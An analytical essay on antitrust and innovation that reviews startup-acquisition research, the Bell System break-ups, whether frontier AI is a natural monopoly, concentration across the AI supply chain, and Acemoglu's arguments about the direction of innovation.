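*Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets* (Eisfeld, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. It uses data on business software to model how takeovers both reward founders and change the competition they face. In simulations, banning all startup takeovers reduced entry by about 16% in the average market, but blocking only expensive purchases by incumbents raised entry slightly.

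Teh, Banerjee and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion about policy in a theoretical paper, *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*, which models a dominant firm facing several startups. The likely target has more reason to enter, because it hopes to sell, while the other startups change what they work on and have less reason to enter. Facing less of a threat from newcomers, the dominant firm may then shelve the technology it bought. A kill zone can therefore lead to what looks like a killer acquisition, even if the buyer originally meant to use the technology. The researchers conclude that regulators may do best to block some takeovers and allow others.

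Jamison's rule that the government must always prove harm is hard to apply to startup takeovers because young startups leave little data to use as evidence. In *Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy*, Bryan and Hovenkamp (2020) argue that the demanding standard of proof has led to almost no intervention, and that regulators should intervene in at least some purchases by dominant firms. In *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024) reject an outright ban because it could discourage founders, but add that incumbents may do less research themselves when they can buy innovations.

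### Licences, hiring and stakes in AI

Large companies have often obtained AI startups' technology and staff without buying them outright. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the employees of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection survived but turned to selling AI to businesses. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the arrangement counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

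Inflection's chatbot, Pi, overlapped with Microsoft's own assistant, so the deal resembles a killer acquisition in one respect. But Microsoft put the team to work on its own AI products, and Inflection might have given up on Pi anyway. We can't test that possibility with a single deal, but Cunningham and colleagues could test it across many drug acquisitions, and they found that overlapping projects were not already failing before the purchase.

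Buying a stake in a startup can also affect the buyer's rivals by taking away an independent supplier, even if the startup never competed with the buyer. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI, which competes with Meta, then wound down its work with Scale.

An investment in a frontier lab leaves the lab in business as a competitor. The FTC's staff report of January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the investors received shares of revenue, some consultation or control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned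 that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change cloud provider and for other developers to get computing power and engineers. The report describes contracts and possible harms but doesn't measure effects on innovation. The investments also allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to challenge Google, so blocking them could have reduced the number of frontier competitors.

Whether AI has a kill zone is unknown. Koski and colleagues mention worries about "quasi-mergers" like Microsoft's with Inflection, but their data end in 2021, before the boom in AI startups. The mechanism that Zingales and colleagues describe may be weaker in AI. A software company can often switch between models easily, so it has less reason to wait for a takeover before trying a new lab's model. The mechanism would be stronger for AI products that customers have to build deeply into their own systems.

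Investors don't appear to be avoiding AI as a whole. Crunchbase, a database of startups, counted more than $100 billion of venture funding for AI companies in 2024, over 80% more than the year before. Barnett makes a similar argument about startups in general, noting that their venture funding in the United States grew from $23 billion in 2005 to $133 billion in 2019 while the giants were buying hundreds of companies. But totals can rise while investors avoid particular lines of business. Much of the AI money also went to a few labs, and some of it came from the cloud companies themselves.

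### The Bell System

The Bell System, which AT&T controlled, is the best test of the premise that antitrust weakens a country's technological leaders. Bell ran most American telephone lines, made the equipment for them, and owned Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell. The government sued in 1949 to separate the equipment maker from the rest. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. Opponents of strict antitrust enforcement now make a similar argument for the largest AI firms. The 1956 settlement kept Bell whole but confined it to telecommunications and required it to license all its existing patents for free.

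This opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited them, compared with similar patents that Bell didn't own. These citations rose by 17% over the first five years. The increase was 32% among young companies and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Bell built less on its earlier patents, but the decline was smaller than the gain elsewhere. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, said the lawsuit allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started".

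Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the market the decree was meant to open. They confirmed in the version published in 2020 that the gains came only from other industries. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own factory and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so competitors could use Bell's inventions but had few ways to reach customers. The same could happen with the order that makes Google share data if Google keeps control over how users reach a search engine.

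The government sued AT&T again in 1974. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Reagan, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the administration. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms in 1984. These firms could buy equipment from anyone, and the share they bought from AT&T's factory fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

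*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies Bell had worked on with patents in similar technologies it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than they otherwise would have, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. The patents also covered a wider range of technologies. Research spending in the industry rose too, so companies were not just patenting more of the same work. Oil-related patents rose by about 15% after the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which also separated a bottleneck from the businesses that relied on it.

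Patenting by Bell and its successors fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, although the number of their most important inventions did not fall. Even after subtracting Bell's losses, patenting across the whole field rose by about 1,065 patents a year. In this case antitrust strengthened American innovation in the field even though it weakened AT&T, the leading firm.

Defenders of large firms point out that Bell Labs, which had relied on steady income from a telephone monopoly, shrank after the break-up. It is hard to say how much of this decline was due to antitrust. AT&T chose to spin off Bell Labs in 1996, twelve years after the break-up, as part of the equipment maker Lucent, which then suffered in the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and now belongs to Nokia of Finland. Watzinger and Schnitzer's results can't settle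 whether the United States lost more than it gained in the long run, because they measure patents only up to 1990. Patent counts also miss much of the value of basic research like the work that won Bell Labs its Nobel prizes.

The gains after the 1984 Bell breakup came from separating the local telephone network from the businesses that needed access to it. The closest equivalent in AI would be separating cloud computing from model development at a company that does both, such as Google. Splitting up a lab that doesn't control infrastructure its competitors need would not open a closed market in the same way, so the Bell results give little reason to expect it to increase innovation.

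## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly, and what concentration would cost

Breaking up a lab would also waste money if frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. The premise that only a few firms can survive the expense of frontier models depends on this idea. Economists call the cost of supplying such a market subadditive, meaning that if C(q) is the cost of producing quantity q, then C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2), however two firms divide the output.

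### Why the definition settles little

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and running it for everyone who wants to use it costs $5 billion. One firm could serve the whole market for $6 billion. Two firms would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $7 billion. If training cost $10 billion, one firm would spend $15 billion and two would spend $25 billion.

The cost is subadditive in both cases, and would be even if training cost one dollar, because the second firm repeats the training without making the models any cheaper to run. The ratio of training cost to demand matters more than subadditivity because it determines how wasteful the duplication is and how many firms can survive.

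| Cost of training | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, two firms | Extra cost of the second firm | Labs that could break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $7 billion | 17% | 20 |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | 67% | 2 |

The last column assumes customers pay $25 billion in total, which leaves $20 billion for training after running costs. Fewer labs would survive in practice, because competition would lower prices. But if running costs and customers' spending grew tenfold along with training costs, the market could support as many labs as before.

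*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that once one firm's factory is full, a second firm may be able to supply further output more cheaply. This is less true of AI, because a lab whose data centres are full can copy its trained model into new ones without training it again. A single lab would lose its cost advantage only if chips or electricity became much more expensive as it grew. In the $1 billion case, its running costs would have to rise from $5 billion to more than $6 billion. The definition of a natural monopoly also assumes identical products, but some customers prefer one lab's model for writing code and another's for mathematics.

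Even if frontier AI were a natural monopoly, that would not justify leaving the winning firm unregulated. Governments usually let one firm supply such a market, but they regulate its prices and service, as they do with electricity networks.

### How one lab could pull away

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI could become more concentrated even though competition was fierce at the time of writing. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a new firm with enough money could still compete. But many online platform markets also went through years of losses and rivalry before one or a few firms took over.

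Korinek and Vipra's main reason is the cost of training. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year, and if demand grows more slowly than that, the market can support fewer and fewer labs. They leave open whether demand or spending will grow faster.

Other inputs also favour the leaders. Publishers increasingly block the programs that collect text for training, which helps companies that own large stores of data. Researchers want to work with plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so newcomers have to pay extra to hire them. A cloud company that owns or funds a lab could deny computing power to the lab's rivals, although such ties can also lower costs.

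AI may also speed up its own development. A lab with better internal models can build the next model faster, then use that model to speed up its work again. If progress doesn't become too difficult, the leader's advantage keeps growing. This could produce a monopoly even in a market large enough to pay for many labs.

### How cheap it is to follow

Goldstein and Salib reply that it is cheap to match the frontier a few months late. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. A leader therefore has little time to charge monopoly prices before followers offer something similar, often as an open-weight model.

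On that estimate, though, waiting six months cuts the cost of matching a model by only about 40%. A $1 billion model would still cost about $600 million to match, and $125 million after two years. DeepSeek's model came out about 21 months after GPT-4, when the trend alone would have cut GPT-4's $100 million cost to about $16 million. Either DeepSeek trained its model for a third of that, or it left more out of its figure.

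Korinek and Vipra note that published training costs usually cover only the final training run and omit the trial runs that led to it. Goldstein and Salib accept that DeepSeek's figure excludes research, but answer that OpenAI's does too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That last point holds for labs that publish their methods, but most leading labs stopped sharing theirs freely after ChatGPT came out.

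Goldstein and Salib compare $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running the models with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion, and conclude that fixed costs don't keep competitors out. But they also say that frontier labs lose money, mainly because they invest so much in research, development and growth. If OpenAI lost money on $13 billion of revenue, it spent more than $7 billion on things other than that training and running. Much of this is also a fixed cost, because a lab can't compete at the frontier without doing research, so the total fixed cost may be several times $1 billion. Investors have been willing to fund it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round and Anthropic announced one of $30 billion.

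Their argument from scaling is stronger for technical performance than for commercial value. Model quality follows a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power. If a tenfold increase cuts a model's error by 11%, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only about 12% higher. But customers may pay far more for a slightly better model if it can finish a job that the other can't. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a model of the industry in which usefulness rises faster than technical performance and demand depends on being better than rivals. In that model, even a leader loses value quickly if it stops improving.

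Goldstein and Salib also argue that AI companies, unlike social networks, don't become unbeatable by collecting users. Labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This depends more on well-designed problems and virtual environments than on user data. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of better quality. Zhang and Zhang show theoretically that user data could still produce a single winner if labs learn from it faster than it goes out of date. The shift to reinforcement learning makes user data less of a force towards monopoly. But environments are expensive to build, which adds to the fixed costs that also favour monopoly.

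Followers also depend on leaders. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, wrote in a 2025 Taipei Times essay that all of DeepSeek's basic methods came from the United States and that its achievement was to combine them better. One of these methods is distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. A lab needs access to those outputs, so it can't distil a model that a rival keeps to itself.

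Leading labs now have stronger models than the ones they sell, and AI writes most of their code, so the gap between released models may understate their lead. So far, the feedback loop hasn't left followers' released models far behind. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the frontier. Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they buy from the leaders.

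Prices have fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model, but only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek cut its price in 2026. Falling prices don't prove that competition is strong, because running costs have also fallen and even a monopolist may pass on some of the saving. The gap between prices and running costs is better evidence, and Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 many observers thought leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. Customers' bills may not fall with prices, since Zhang and Zhang expect cheaper tokens to encourage software that uses far more of them.

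Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should tolerate some market power in AI, because temporary profits reward the leaders and followers soon compete them away. They argue mainly against utility-style regulation of prices and quality, and don't object in the same way to policies that add competitors. Their argument offers little support for mergers between labs, since a leader that buys its closest follower removes the competition that is supposed to keep its profits temporary.

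### Which parts of the supply chain are concentrated

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI, the standard index of concentration, for the markets that supply AI. The index rises steeply up the supply chain, from the models to the equipment that makes the chips.

| Market | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% for the largest provider | 1,149 |
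| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% for the largest firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 90% for TSMC of Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | 100% for ASML of the Netherlands | 10,000 |

The figure for models comes from a single day, 20 July 2026, on the OpenRouter marketplace, whose customers are unusually willing to switch models. The data leave out ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users and companies that buy directly from a lab. They also measure use rather than revenue, which gives more weight to cheap models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter activity that month, which would be a surprisingly high share for the American market as a whole.

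Spending data from the end of 2023 show a much more concentrated market. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI then had 39% of the market for generative AI and Microsoft 30%, and both relied on OpenAI's models. Counting them as one supplier gives an HHI of at least 4,761. New competition since 2023 explains part of the difference from Akimitsu's figure, but the choice of data probably does too. Akimitsu's figure is therefore weak evidence that AI models raise no antitrust concerns.

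Akimitsu argues that antitrust can do least where concentration is greatest, because those suppliers are foreign or state-controlled. An American court can't create a second maker of lithography machines or a new gallium refinery outside China, which produces about 99% of the world's gallium. The main danger in these markets is losing the supply altogether, as happened when China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Industrial policy and export controls are better suited to that problem, and easing antitrust for American AI labs would do nothing about it.

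AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, are an important exception. Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86% of them, which alone implies an HHI of at least 7,396. In 2024, the Justice Department investigated its purchase of the software startup Run:ai. Merger review also matters in cloud computing, even though the HHI there is lower. If the top three companies had 21% each, a merger between two of them would raise the HHI from 1,410 to about 2,290, well above the level at which the agencies presume harm.

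### What concentration would cost

The most direct cost would be higher prices. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition holds their profits to 1%, or $100 billion each. If market power raised that margin to 30% on the same revenue, each would make $3 trillion a year. Korinek and Vipra say that if AI could do most intellectual work, whoever controlled it would also have great political power.

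Acemoglu is more concerned about the direction of innovation, meaning which technologies get developed. In a 2024 conversation with Lina Khan, he said he wouldn't care about antitrust if all it did was cut prices by 5% (transcript in CEPR's *Reinvigorating Antitrust*, 2024). He wants antitrust to disrupt dominant companies that are committed to automating work and collecting personal data, so that others can develop tools that make workers more productive.

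Acemoglu's formal model in *Distorted Innovation* (2023) supports a narrower claim, that researchers choosing between two technologies put too much effort into the one with the higher markup. Suppose two inventions would each be worth $100 million to users, but a seller could keep $60 million from one and only $20 million from the other. Researchers will favour the first even if the second costs somewhat less to develop. Concentration distorts the choice only if it raises the markup on one technology more than on the other.

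The best evidence for this effect comes from medicine, where patents reward late-stage cancer treatments more than prevention. Acemoglu also estimates that industry invests too much in automation, but the calculation assumes equal markups, and the distortion comes from the labour market, where wages exceed what employing someone costs society. The estimate therefore doesn't measure any effect of concentration. Acemoglu leaves to future research whether AI researchers are biased towards automation.

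*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) explains why even a market with many firms might neglect alternative technologies. Suppose an improvement to today's technology earns 1 now and could earn 1 again later. There is a 50% chance that an alternative will have replaced today's technology by then, and an 80% chance that someone else will have improved on the researcher's work and taken the later profit. Improving today's technology is worth 1.1 to the researcher, while improving the alternative, which earns nothing now, is worth only 0.1. Society also benefits from the later improvements, so if each adds 20% to quality, the values to society are 1.58 and 0.58. Improving today's technology is therefore worth 11 times as much as improving the alternative to the researcher, but less than 3 times as much to society.

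In this model, the bias gets worse as innovators replace one another faster, so fierce competition between labs could make their research more alike. Acemoglu argues that having researchers with different interests and beliefs would partly correct the bias, so more firms would help only if they added that variety.

This explains what happened in AI better than concentration does. In his Taipei Times essay, Acemoglu complained that all the leading American companies had much the same plan, which was to add more data and computing power. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as independent startups, and he conceded that DeepSeek's approach was broadly the same. He blamed "groupthink", which a break-up wouldn't necessarily end. DeepSeek's cheaper methods are some evidence that an outsider can widen the range of approaches being tried.

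Acemoglu made a similar point about Meta, telling Khan that splitting it into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would not change its business model of holding people's attention and selling advertising. The smaller companies might even use personal data more aggressively to win market share. He therefore wants antitrust combined with other policies, such as a tax on digital advertising and subsidies for socially useful technologies.

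Events since 2025 have also weakened his criticism of scaling. He called the scaling laws "yet-to-be-proven" and doubted that the industry was on the right path. Models built largely on that approach now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The labs may have chosen the same approach because it worked. However, the progress also relied on reinforcement learning, one of the methods he had praised DeepSeek for using more heavily. His question about direction also remains open, because a lab can use the same advances to replace workers or to help them.
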